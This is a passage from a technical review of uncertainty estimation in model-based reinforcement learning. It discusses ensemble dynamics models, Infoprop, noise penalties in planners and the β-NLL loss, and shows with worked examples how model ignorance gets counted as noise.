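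Ignoring the noise is easier to justify when it comes from the sensors than when it moves the robot. A sensor error doesn't change the robot's position, so it shouldn't change the simulated trajectory. When a wheel slips, however, every later step starts from the new position. In their tests with disturbances, Huang and colleagues added noise to the observed states, which resembles sensor error.

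### Rewarding ignorance and penalising noise

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner that uses both the ignorance and noise terms, with opposite signs. It runs two kinds of rollout for each candidate action sequence. The first uses ordinary particles that switch ensemble members at every step. The planner estimates the noise at each step by averaging the variance outputs at the particles' positions, not by measuring how far the particles have scattered. Switching therefore contaminates the noise term only by moving the particles to other states.

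To estimate ignorance, the program also rolls out each member's mean prediction separately, feeding each mean back to the same member as its next input. At every step, it computes the variance of these means across the members. In the two-member example, this variance is 0.01 after one step and 0.04 after two. These values match those under TS∞, but the method uses one extra trajectory per member instead of a group of particles. The noise term is 0.01 at each step because it covers only the noise that enters at that step.

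Vlastelica and colleagues add the variance of the members' variance outputs to the ignorance term. The added term accounts for uncertainty about the noise level, but it has fourth-power units while the ignorance term has squared units, so their balance depends on the scale of the state.

The cost of an action sequence is then

$$\text{cost} = \text{expected task cost} + w_a \sum_t \sqrt{\text{noise}_t} - w_e \sum_t \sqrt{\text{ignorance}_t} + \text{safety cost}$$

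where $w_a$ and $w_e$ are weights that the engineer chooses. The planner avoids noisy states and seeks out unfamiliar ones, where new data would improve the model. The safety cost is a large penalty for each step at which the probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit. It uses the combined spread of all particles, because a crash is equally bad whichever kind of uncertainty leads to it.

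The clearest test was a simulated maze in which a cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls but is long, the lower one has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest but has random side winds. Standard PETS found the lower bridge and stopped exploring, while the ignorance bonus led the new planner to visit much more of the maze. For the risk test, both planners used the same ensemble, trained on data from exploration with the bonus. Over 50 runs, PETS reached the goal 58% of the time, and the planner with a noise penalty reached it up to 96% of the time. A larger penalty made the cube move so slowly that it lost reward.

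In a second task, a half-cheetah's actions became noisy when it ran faster than a set speed. The planner learned its model from scratch, and the noise penalty led to higher returns sooner. Without the penalty, a planner detects a risk only if one of its few particles happens to fail.

In the other two tasks, the planners simulated the future with copies of the true simulator, including its noise, instead of a learned ensemble. A robot arm had to move a box with a gripper that became noisy over part of the table, and a four-legged robot had to lean over an object without touching it. With the noise penalty, the arm dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs because it slid the box across the noisy area. This shows that a noise penalty can help when the noise estimate is correct, but it doesn't show whether a trained ensemble provides a correct estimate.

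### Infoprop: taking the ignorance out of the rollout

Even a good estimate of the model's ignorance does not stop that ignorance from scattering the particles. An agent trained on the simulated states therefore practises on a system more random than the real one. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) proposed Infoprop, which removes the ensemble's disagreement from the simulated states and stops a rollout when the loss of information becomes too large. The Mini Wheelbot learned to race from an ensemble that used this method.

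**Fusing the members.** At each step, Infoprop combines the members' Gaussians into one estimate of the real transition law:

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac1B \sum_b \Sigma_b^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\, \frac1B \sum_b \Sigma_b^{-1}\mu_b$$

Frauenknecht and colleagues fuse the members' predictions with covariance intersection, a method for estimates whose errors are correlated to an unknown degree. Members with higher precision, the inverse of variance, count for more. With equal weights, the method averages the precisions, so five variances of 0.04 fuse to 0.04. If the errors were independent, the precisions would add up, and the fused variance would be 0.008.

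The fused variance is therefore lower than the average of the members' variances whenever those variances differ. For example, variances of 0.01 and 0.09 average to 0.05, but their precisions of 100 and 11.1 average to 55.6, which corresponds to a variance of 0.018. The noise estimate falls by almost two thirds although the data have not changed. Fusion also shifts the mean. If the members predict 1.0 and 1.2, the plain average is 1.1, but the fused mean is 1.02 because the first member has nine times the weight of the second.

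**Measuring the disagreement.** The epistemic covariance is the average squared distance of the members' means from the fused mean:

$$\Sigma^\Delta = \frac1B \sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)(\mu_b - \bar\mu)^\top$$

In the same example it is 0.016, compared with 0.010 around the plain average. The two terms add up to 0.034, but the variance of the mixture is 0.060, so they no longer split the total variance.

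**Inferring the state.** Infoprop draws a state $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen member, as in TS1. It treats this draw as the real next state plus an error from the model's ignorance, and estimates the real state with a Kalman update, the standard formula for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

$$K = \bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (I-K)\bar\Sigma$$

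Suppose the fused mean is 1.0, the noise is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.02. Then $K$ is 2/3. A draw of 1.3 gives an inferred mean of 1.2 with a variance of 0.013, and the program draws the next state from this narrower Gaussian. Over many draws, the inferred means have a variance of $(2/3)^2 \times 0.06 = 0.027$. Adding the remaining 0.013 gives 0.04, so the rollout spreads only as much as the estimated noise requires.

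This result assumes that the draw's variance is the sum of the two terms, which is true when all variance outputs are equal. In the example with outputs of 0.01 and 0.09, the states end up with a variance of about 0.025 instead of the fused 0.018.

At each step, the entropy of the inferred state measures how much uncertainty about the real state remains given the model's draw. If the ensemble members agree perfectly, the draw determines the real state and no information is lost. Adding the entropies over the steps gives the information lost along the whole rollout.

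For one component, the inferred variance equals the noise times the disagreement, divided by their sum. When the disagreement is small compared with the noise, the score follows it closely. When the disagreement is large, the inferred variance levels off at the noise estimate. The inferred variance is about 0.0001 with a noise of 0.0001 and a disagreement of 1, and about 0.0002 with a noise of 0.04 and a disagreement of 0.0002. The score is higher in the second case, although the disagreement about the mean is 5,000 times smaller. The score may therefore miss severe ignorance in nearly deterministic systems, or where the variance outputs are far too small.

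### When Infoprop stops

Infoprop has two stopping rules, and both take their thresholds from the recorded transitions. After each round of training, it computes the one-step entropy of each state component separately for every recorded transition.

- A rollout stops if the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of these values. This rule is meant to catch states unlike the data.
- It also stops if the summed entropy exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. This limits the build-up of small errors, with a budget equal to 100 steps as accurate as the model's best 1%.

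A rollout ends as soon as any component breaks either rule. For the hopper's 11 components, the one-step rule would reject between 1% and 11% of the recorded transitions, depending on how often several components exceed their limits on the same transition. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same percentiles and the same factor of 100 in all their main experiments, without further tuning.

### Results on the random walk and the hopper

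In the one-dimensional random walk, each step adds the action and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Frauenknecht and colleagues simulated 1,000 true rollouts of 100 steps and trained five networks on them, each with a single hidden layer of two neurons. With TS1, the simulated rollouts soon spread much more widely than the true ones. With Infoprop, they stayed close to the true distribution and were slightly more random.

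The paper presents this slight excess as a sign that the model doesn't understate the noise. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the actions were also random, with at least 100 times the variance of the noise. If each rollout drew its own actions, they caused almost all of the true spread, and an error in the noise estimate would have been hard to see. The experiment does show that Infoprop removes the spread caused by disagreement.

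On the hopper, an agent was trained for 120,000 steps, and the model was then rolled out from recorded states. After 20 steps without any stopping rule, the Infoprop states matched the real data much better than the TS1 states. Infoprop was also compared with two earlier methods based on TS1: MBPO, whose fixed schedule gave 11 steps here, and MACURA, which adapts the length to the one-step uncertainty, up to 10 steps. Infoprop produced consistent states over as many as 100 steps. When all three methods had a limit of 100, MBPO's states scattered widely, and MACURA's stayed consistent only in the early part. These comparisons are plots of one component at a time and don't measure how well model ignorance was separated from noise.

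Agents trained on Infoprop states matched or outperformed those trained with MACURA on several simulated robots, and clearly outperformed those trained with MBPO. Training became unstable on the humanoid, though. On the hopper, setting the one-step limit at the 97th percentile gave the most accurate data but unstable returns, while a looser limit at the 99.99th percentile gave steadier learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the agent overfits to the cleaner data, and layer normalization, a standard remedy for overfitting, stabilised the training. An agent's return therefore does not reliably indicate how accurate the rollouts are.

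### The two assumptions behind Infoprop

Infoprop assumes that the predicted variances never understate the real noise and that the model's bias is negligible, meaning that its mean prediction is right on average. Both assumptions need to hold only in the region where the entropy of a single step is below the threshold. But that entropy is computed from the same ensemble, so if the members are confidently wrong somewhere, the entropy is low there and the region includes states where the assumptions fail.

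The assumption about noise has to hold for every member, because fusion gives the most confident member the most weight. If the true noise is 0.05 and two members output 0.01 and 0.09, their average is right, but the fused value of 0.018 is far too low. The error is larger when one member's variance output collapses, as Chua and colleagues saw away from the data. If four members output 0.04 and the fifth outputs 0.0001, the fused variance is about 0.0005, and the fifth member has 99% of the weight in the mean. Lower bounds on the variance outputs limit this effect.

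The assumption allows variance outputs that are too large, which make the rollout spread too widely. Infoprop removes only the ignorance that appears as disagreement between the members' means, so if a member's variance output includes some of its ignorance, fusion treats that part as real noise. The bias assumption fails when all members make the same mistake. The disagreement is then small, $K$ is close to 1, and the rollout follows the shared error without triggering either stopping rule.

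Other work suggests that disagreement between ensemble members is sometimes too small. *HopCast* (2025) compared the calibration of different ways to chain an ensemble's predictions, that is, whether the predicted intervals contain the true outcomes as often as they should. Trajectory sampling did better on average than passing on only the mean. It also did better than moment matching, which replaces all the particles with a single Gaussian at every step and produced overly wide intervals. The paper also reports that adding members increases the ensemble's uncertainty only up to a plateau, where the model is still overconfident in some cases.

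This is compatible with the finding that trajectory sampling overstates the randomness of the system, because the two results concern different uses of the model. Simulated training data should be as random as the real system, so they should not include the model's ignorance. An interval meant to contain the next real state must also allow for the model's own error. A mismatch alarm compares predictions with real states, so a threshold based only on the spread of Infoprop states would be too tight wherever the model is still ignorant.

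## Ignorance counted as noise

Trajectory sampling, noise penalties and Infoprop all treat a member's variance output as an estimate of the system's noise. But training fits this output to the squared errors of the member's mean prediction, whatever their cause. When all members make the same error, their mean predictions agree, so splitting the ensemble's variance into disagreement and noise counts the entire error as noise.

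### What the variance output converges to

Take one component of the next state, at one state and action. Suppose the real system produces values with mean $f$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, and member $b$ predicts the mean $\mu_b$. The training loss is lowest when the variance output equals the average squared distance between the observed values and the prediction. That average has no cross term, because the noise averages to zero, so the best variance output is

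$$\sigma_b^2 = \sigma^2 + (f - \mu_b)^2$$

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use this result in *Position* to argue that the common ways of separating noise from ignorance are incomplete. An error in the mean is a form of ignorance, but it raises the noise estimate.

Averaging the formula over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2 = \sigma^2 + (f - \bar\mu)^2 + \text{disagreement}$$

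where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the members' means. Suppose the true mean is 1.0, the true noise variance is 0.04, and five members predict 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. Their average is off by 0.3, so the shared squared error is 0.09, and the disagreement is 0.02. The variance outputs average 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.15, almost four times the real noise. The ensemble reports an ignorance of 0.02, although its mean has a squared error of 0.09.

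The total variance in this example is 0.17, and the actual average squared residual is 0.13. The predicted distance of the next state from the mean is therefore roughly right, but the cause it implies for that distance is wrong.

The formula assumes that the mean does not fit the noise in individual training transitions. If it does, the training errors are too small, and so are the variance outputs.

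### Where shared errors come from

Model ignorance can be counted as noise when the state description lacks a variable that affects the outcome, or when the networks are too simple for the real transition law or poorly trained. It can also happen when the dynamics are multimodal, meaning the outcome distribution has several separate peaks, but each member can predict only one Gaussian. Mittag and colleagues mention limited model capacity and multimodal dynamics as reasons for large residuals in a system that has not changed.

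More data from the same sensors does not supply a missing variable or add a second peak to a Gaussian. It may correct a poor fit, depending on the cause.

### A missing variable: unseen ice

Suppose a wheeled robot records its velocity and motor command. On dry ground, the next velocity has a variance of 0.01. One time in five the wheels are on ice, which lowers the next velocity by 0.5, and the robot has no sensor for ice.

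The mean next velocity is then 0.1 lower than on dry ground. The presence or absence of ice adds a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5^2 = 0.04$, so the variance output tends to 0.05. With $n$ transitions from the same velocity and command, the variance between the members' means is about $0.05/n$. This is 0.0005 for 100 transitions and 0.000005 for 10,000, while the variance output stays at 0.05.

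If the robot gets an ice sensor and the members receive its reading as an input, they can learn separate means for ice and dry ground, and each prediction then has a variance of 0.01. The sensor removes the 0.04 of variance that came from using a single mean for both surfaces. That mean was off by 0.1 on dry ground and by 0.4 on ice, so its average squared error was $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0.04$.

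### Whether the 0.04 was ever noise

Aleatoric uncertainty is defined relative to a given state description, so the 0.04 is noise, and the members have learned the mean and the variance correctly. A planner that must keep the robot away from a ledge needs the full 0.05.

There are also good reasons to call it ignorance, since its size depends on when and where the engineer collected the data. If ice had covered half of the test ground, the variance output would have been $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.0725$, and in summer it would have been 0.01. The members' estimate of "noise" therefore depends on the weather during data collection and becomes wrong when the weather changes.

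The robot can also stay on ice for several steps, whereas the ensemble treats the variance at each step as a fresh random draw. Suppose the robot stays on the same surface for ten steps and loses another 0.5 in velocity at every step on ice. A rollout gives the final velocity a variance of $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. In fact, the robot loses 5.0 to ice in one case out of five and nothing in the others, so the variance is $10 \times 0.01 + 0.16 \times 25 = 4.1$. The ten-step variance from the rollout is about eight times too small, even though the one-step variance was exactly right.

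This persistence also makes it possible to reduce the error without a new sensor. The velocities expected on ice and on dry ground differ by 0.5, or five standard deviations of the ordinary noise. Classifying the surface from the previous transition, with a threshold halfway between the two velocities, would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A member that receives the previous velocity and command as extra inputs can infer the surface in the same way and remove most of the 0.04, except at the steps where the robot enters or leaves the ice. The command history in the excavator's state serves the same purpose for hydraulic pressure.

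Jiménez and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty that more data, a better model specification or a different learning algorithm can reduce. A new input could count as a better specification, and the 0.04 would then be ignorance. The definition matters less than the decision being made. For a controller that must act now, the 0.04 is as unpredictable as any other noise. For an engineer deciding between more test drives and a better sensor, the 0.04 is the part worth removing, but the ensemble does not separate it from the 0.01 that no sensor would remove.

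### One Gaussian for two outcomes

The velocity distribution in the ice example also has two peaks, one at the dry-ground velocity and one 0.5 below it. The best single Gaussian has a mean 0.1 below the dry-ground velocity and a standard deviation of 0.22. It assigns 28% probability to velocities between 0.15 and 0.35 below the dry-ground velocity, but the real velocity falls in that range only about 7% of the time.

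The variance output is still correct here, so the variance split does not reveal the error, which is in the shape of the distribution. Jiménez and colleagues describe such errors with a more general decomposition, which splits the expected loss into the randomness of the true distribution, a "generalized bias" and a "generalized variance". The bias is the distance from the true distribution to the average prediction. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this distance is a KL divergence, which is about 0.32 nats per transition in the ice example. The bias appears in neither the average variance output nor the disagreement.

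A richer output distribution removes this error. Each member could output the means, variances and weights of two Gaussians, or use a normalizing flow, as Berry and Meger's members do. On the ice data, a two-Gaussian output would gain about 0.3 nats of log-likelihood per transition and give the planner two distinct predicted outcomes instead of a single blurred one.

The richer output does not change the variance split. A member that predicts both peaks correctly still has a variance of 0.05, all of which counts as noise. But the two narrow peaks, with weights of 80% and 20%, suggest to the engineer an unrecorded condition that is either present or absent. Sometimes the condition is too fine to measure. When a ball strikes an edge, for example, a better camera would make the outcome predictable only down to the camera's precision.

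### Bias that the ensemble does not register

Even with a complete state description and Gaussian noise, all ensemble members may fit the same part of the data badly. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two sources of this bias. Approximation error is the distance between the truth and the best model in the class, and it vanishes for networks large enough to represent any function. Estimation bias, which they consider the more neglected problem in deep learning, comes from limited data and from regularization methods, such as weight decay and early stopping, that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

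Regularization moves ignorance into the noise term. It makes the networks less sensitive to random variation in the training data and initial weights, so their predicted means disagree less. It also pulls those means away from the truth, so the networks predict larger variances.

To demonstrate the effect, they generated data from a curve with a known mean and known noise:

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \epsilon, \qquad \text{noise variance } x^4$$

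For $x$ below 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full cycles and has very little noise. Above 0.4, it is smooth but noisy. The sampling scheme puts only about 18 of every 100 points below 0.4, too few to trace the cycles. The deep ensemble's mean missed the curve there. The disagreement between members was low, and their variance outputs were high even though the real noise is close to zero.

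To measure all of the ignorance, they also drew 20 separate datasets from the same curve and trained ten networks on each, so the spread between networks reflected both the choice of data and the random starting weights. The table gives averages over the test points.

| Training points | Estimate | Variance between means | Bias | Distance of the noise estimate from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
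| 100 | 20 datasets, ten networks each | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.248 |
| 100 | Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.235 |
| 100 | Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.239 |
| 500 | 20 datasets, ten networks each | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| 500 | Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 500 | Bootstrap ensemble | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0.131 |

With 100 points, the ensembles' disagreement was only about a sixth of the full variance. Members trained on the same points share the same sampling error, so their disagreement mainly reflects their random starting weights. Bootstrap samples did not help in this test, although in theory they should.

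The full variance doesn't include the bias either. The deep ensemble's bias of 0.147, squared to match the units of the variance, is at least 0.022, or three times the ensemble's disagreement.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that more data does not correct the noise estimate in the hard region, where the networks grow more confident but remain wrong. In the table's averages, however, the gap between the estimated and true noise roughly halved between 100 and 500 points. Both findings fit their description of the plots, in which the noise estimate improves in the smooth region but stays too high in the hard one. These results come from a one-dimensional curve with at most 500 points. They report the same problems on a real dataset, and recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

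### How the loss can preserve a poor fit

The training loss can also cause bias. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a simple sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but still missed much of the curve after 10 million updates with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The failure recurred across optimizers, hyperparameters and network architectures.

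The cause lies in the gradient, which determines how strongly each transition changes the network's mean prediction:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \mu} \propto \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma_b^2}$$

The loss divides each error by the predicted variance. At first, the network finds roughly the best straight line through the data, and the predicted variance grows to match the errors. The errors above and below the line balance, so the loss does little to bend it. Where the network begins to follow the curve, the variance shrinks and those points gain weight, which improves their fit further. Elsewhere the variance stays high and the weight low.

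In the example, the average squared error is about $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$ where the prediction is a flat line, and only the noise variance of 0.0001 remains where the fit is good. A point in the well-fitted part therefore has 800 times the weight of a point in the badly fitted part. A typical error of 0.01 in the well-fitted part produces a gradient of about 100, while a typical error of 0.28 in the badly fitted part produces one of about 3.5. Seitzer and colleagues express this imbalance as a sampling probability. By the end of training, the loss was equivalent to sampling points from the badly fitted region about 100 times less often than uniform sampling would.

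In the badly fitted part, the variance output is about 0.08, which an engineer would read as strong noise in a system that has almost none. Seitzer and colleagues studied single networks, but the failure recurred across ten random seeds. Ensemble members that differ only in their seeds could therefore share it, in which case they would disagree little.

The same weighting is useful when the variance comes from real noise, as Canales and colleagues suspect in their excavator model. But the loss has the same form whether a transition is random or the network has not yet learned to predict it. Seitzer and colleagues found such unlearned transitions in data from a simulated sliding object. The network trained with the Gaussian loss predicted high variance for a fraction of the data, which then had little effect on training. Those points captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

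### The β-NLL correction

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a loss called β-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. It multiplies each transition's loss by the predicted variance raised to the power $\beta$, and treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma_b^{2 - 2\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary Gaussian loss. With $\beta = 1$ the variance cancels and the mean trains as it would under squared error. With $\beta = 0.5$ the loss divides errors by the standard deviation, which reduces the 800-fold imbalance in the sine example to about 28-fold.

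They tested it on two datasets of simulated dynamics, one of an object sliding along a line and the other of a robot arm picking up and placing an object. The table shows the root mean squared prediction error (times 1,000) and the log-likelihood on test data, averaged over five random seeds. The Student-t distribution in the last row resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails.

| Training loss | Sliding object: error | Sliding object: log-likelihood | Pick and place: error | Pick and place: log-likelihood |
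|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL (β = 0) | 19.2 | 7.97 | 1.63 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 6.4 | 9.28 | 0.96 | 24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 7.4 | 6.58 | 1.02 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 6.8 | none | 1.03 | none |
| Student-t | 15.5 | 11.30 | 1.17 | 30.4 |

β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ reduced the error by two thirds on the sliding object and by about 40% on the pick-and-place task, compared with the Gaussian loss. The Gaussian loss was also much more sensitive to hyperparameters. The Student-t loss reached a higher likelihood than β-NLL on both tasks, but its mean predictions were less accurate. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that the Student-t loss benefits from representing uncertainty about the variance.

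The correction adds a hyperparameter, and the value of the loss no longer indicates how good the model is, so an engineer also has to monitor the ordinary likelihood. The correction sometimes lowers that likelihood. On a task that predicts the depth of each point in an image, $\beta = 0.5$ slightly reduced the error, but the log-likelihood dropped from −4.52 to −7.50. On 12 small standard datasets, the plain squared error was statistically level with the most accurate method on all 12, $\beta = 0.5$ on seven, and the Gaussian loss on five.

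A larger $\beta$ also gives more influence to transitions that are inherently noisy. To choose $\beta$ well, the modeller must already have a view on whether the large residuals are noise or unlearned structure, which is what the variance output was supposed to show. Seitzer and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to the modeller, with 0.5 as a starting point.

β-NLL does not change the value to which the variance output converges. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, it only changes the path that the mean takes during training. If the mean improves, the squared error shrinks and less ignorance enters the noise term. Any error that remains still counts as noise.

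### How common the fault is

In later experiments, reported in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not observe the training fault. Many existing losses performed well when they trained until the mean stopped improving and then recalibrated the variances on held-out data. When they predicted one of the energies in QM9, a standard set of small molecules, the average error was 5.89 with the Gaussian loss, 5.48 with β-NLL and 5.64 with a mean trained at constant variance. These differences are far smaller than those on the sliding object.

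Longer training may explain part of the contrast but not all of it, since the sine example failed even after 10 million updates. Network size may also matter. Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training point, and Seitzer and colleagues saw somewhat better results with larger networks.

In such large networks, Jordahn and colleagues found the opposite problem. The mean passes through the training points, noise included, so the training errors approach zero. The loss then keeps falling as the predicted variances shrink, and without held-out data they shrink almost to nothing. A dynamics ensemble can therefore overstate the noise in states it fits badly and understate it in states it fits too closely.

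### Training the mean and the variance separately

Several remedies keep the variance from interfering with the mean. Split training first fits the mean alone and then alternates between the mean and the variance, so an engineer must choose the length of the first phase. *CAAL* (2026), a method for choosing which data to collect for atmospheric predictions, applies a related idea to ensembles by training the members with an objective that decouples the mean from the variance.

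Faithful heteroscedastic regression (Stirn and colleagues, 2023) goes further by preventing the variance output from influencing the layers it shares with the mean. It also rescales the gradient on the mean so that the mean learns exactly as it would under squared error. Jordahn and colleagues consider it the only earlier method that fixes the training fault without requiring extra tuning or making the mean less accurate.

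The faithful method's weakness is that its shared layers learn only what helps to predict the mean. Suppose a wet floor makes a robot's slips more variable but leaves its average speed unchanged. Training only on the mean does not encourage the shared layers to retain whether the floor is wet, so the variance output may report the same average noise for wet and dry floors. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this loss of information is widespread. On the QM9 energy, the faithful method had a mean error of 5.62 but a negative log-likelihood of −2.32, worse than the −2.93 of the ordinary Gaussian loss.

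Their own method trains an ordinary network to predict the mean, freezes it, and then fits simple variance outputs to several of its intermediate layers, which retain more information about the input. Training these outputs on held-out data prevents the variances from collapsing. On the same energy, the method reached −3.46 with a mean error of 5.64.

Fitting the variance to held-out errors during training makes it a better measure of how wrong the mean prediction will be, but a worse measure of the noise alone, because it then contains the full squared error of the mean, including errors that a larger dataset or a better network would remove. Jordahn and colleagues state that all the remaining error goes into the variance and is counted as aleatoric.

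### What the mislabelled error does to a planner

For some purposes, it makes little difference whether the learned variance is labelled ignorance or noise. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, train a single network on robot dynamics with the ordinary Gaussian loss and plan motions that are likely to end at the goal. In a pushing task, the planner may choose a longer path that pushes the object from a more stable side. They write that the learned variance mainly reflects randomness, model mismatch and unmodelled interactions. A planner has to allow for all of these to reach its goal.

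Counting ignorance as noise matters when the planner treats the two differently, as Vlastelica and colleagues' planner does. In a region that all ensemble members fit equally badly, they predict high variance but disagree little. The planner then applies a large noise penalty and a small ignorance bonus, so the robot avoids the region and collects few of the transitions that might have corrected the fit.

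## When all members agree and are wrong

In states that every member fits badly, the variance outputs are still high, so a noise penalty keeps a planner away. This protection can fail far from the training data, where training does not constrain the variance outputs and they may be low. The members may also disagree little there, because they may extrapolate to the same wrong prediction.

### Why members extrapolate alike

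The members of a standard deep ensemble share their architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). Bootstrap samples also overlap, since about 63% of the distinct transitions in one appear in any other. No bootstrap sample can contain a state that the robot never visited.

The shared architecture determines how a prediction continues beyond the data. The networks in PETS use the swish activation function, which is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly a straight line for large positive ones. A member's mean prediction therefore tends to continue in a nearly straight line far from the data.

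Suppose the speed of an excavator's boom rises in proportion to the command up to 60% of the range, where the valve is fully open, and stays constant above that. Ensemble members trained on commands up to 50% have data only from the linear part. At full command, five members might predict speeds of 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03, when the real speed is 0.6. The variance of their predictions is 0.0004, while the squared error of their mean is 0.16, 400 times as large.

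### What resampling and random weights each add

A model with two weights illustrates what each source of diversity contributes. It predicts a vehicle's change in speed as a weighted sum of the motor command and the ground's tilt. The data are 100 transitions on flat ground, with a mean squared command of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. In reality, each unit of tilt lowers the speed by 0.5.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. On flat ground the tilt is always zero, so the tilt weight keeps its random initial value. The command weight converges to the value that best fits the data, whatever its initial value. The table shows the expected disagreement at a command of 1, on flat ground and at a tilt of 2.

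| What differs between the members | Disagreement on flat ground | Disagreement at a tilt of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples only | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Initial weights only, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Initial weights only, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Initial weights only, with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

If the members' tilt weights average close to zero, the squared error of their mean prediction at a tilt of 2 is about 1.0. Resampling shows how precisely the data determine the command weight, but it adds no diversity in the tilt weights. Random initial weights make the members disagree on the slope, but the size of that disagreement depends on a training setting, not on how much the tilt matters. Weight decay removes even this disagreement. It shrinks all weights slightly at every update, and no data counteract this for the tilt weights, so every member ends up predicting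 that slopes have no effect.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than data points and no noise. Training adds the same smallest-weight solution to every member and leaves the initial weights unchanged in every direction that the data do not cover. The disagreement at an input $x_\star$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2$$

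where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in the uncovered directions. If the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance has the same form with $\tau$ in place of $\alpha$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. In experiments with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 members, the measured disagreement matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%.

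The formula illustrates a mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect in a real ensemble, because neural networks aren't linear and their initial weights also affect predictions near the data. It shows that more driving on flat ground would not help determine the tilt weight, while a few transitions on a slope would determine it. Young therefore distinguishes between ignorance that more data from the same source can reduce and ignorance that only data from a different source can reduce, but ensemble disagreement does not indicate which kind is present.

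### Training that removes the disagreement

Young also describes a case in which good training removes the signal. All observations come from one condition, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. In a second condition, a hidden property determines the outcome with 90% reliability. The observations contain no information about this property, so the correct amount of ignorance about the second condition stays at 0.368 nats no matter how many are collected.

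If networks train on many instances of this problem, each with its own hidden property, the best prediction for the second condition is 50%, and every member learns it. In Young's experiment with eight members, the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The 50% prediction is well calibrated, but almost all the uncertainty is attributed to noise. If each member instead represented one possible value of the property, it would predict 10% or 90%, and the disagreement between members would roughly reflect their ignorance of the property.

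This result applies most directly to models that learn from many different systems. A dynamics ensemble trained once on data from one robot is closer to the linear case, and Young places practical ensembles between the two.

### Bounds on the variance output

To keep the variance outputs from collapsing or exploding, Chua and colleagues limited each one to roughly its range on the training data. They did this with the softplus function, $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, which is close to zero for large negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$.

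The network outputs the logarithm of a variance, $\ell$. The program then applies three steps, with learned bounds $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\min}$:

1. **Upper bound:** $\ell' = \ell_{\max} - \text{softplus}(\ell_{\max} - \ell)$. If $\ell$ is far below the upper bound, the softplus term is almost exactly $\ell_{\max} - \ell$, so the value hardly changes. If $\ell$ is far above the bound, the term is almost zero and the result is almost $\ell_{\max}$.
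2. **Lower bound:** $\ell'' = \ell_{\min} + \text{softplus}(\ell' - \ell_{\min})$. This does the same in the other direction, so a value far below the lower bound becomes almost $\ell_{\min}$.
3. **Variance:** $\sigma^2 = e^{\ell''}$. The exponential turns the logarithm back into a positive variance.

Written in terms of variances, the three steps reduce to one formula:

$$\sigma^2 = v_{\min} + \frac{v \, v_{\max}}{v + v_{\max}}$$

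where $v = e^{\ell}$ is the raw variance and $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the bounds. With bounds of 0.0001 and 0.01, a raw variance of a million becomes 0.0101, and a raw variance of one billionth becomes 0.0001. A plain cut-off would have similar limits, but it would give a zero gradient outside them, and training could no longer correct an output there.

The bounds are trainable. A small penalty in the loss pushes the upper bound down and the lower bound up, so that neither drifts beyond the variances the members output on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly.

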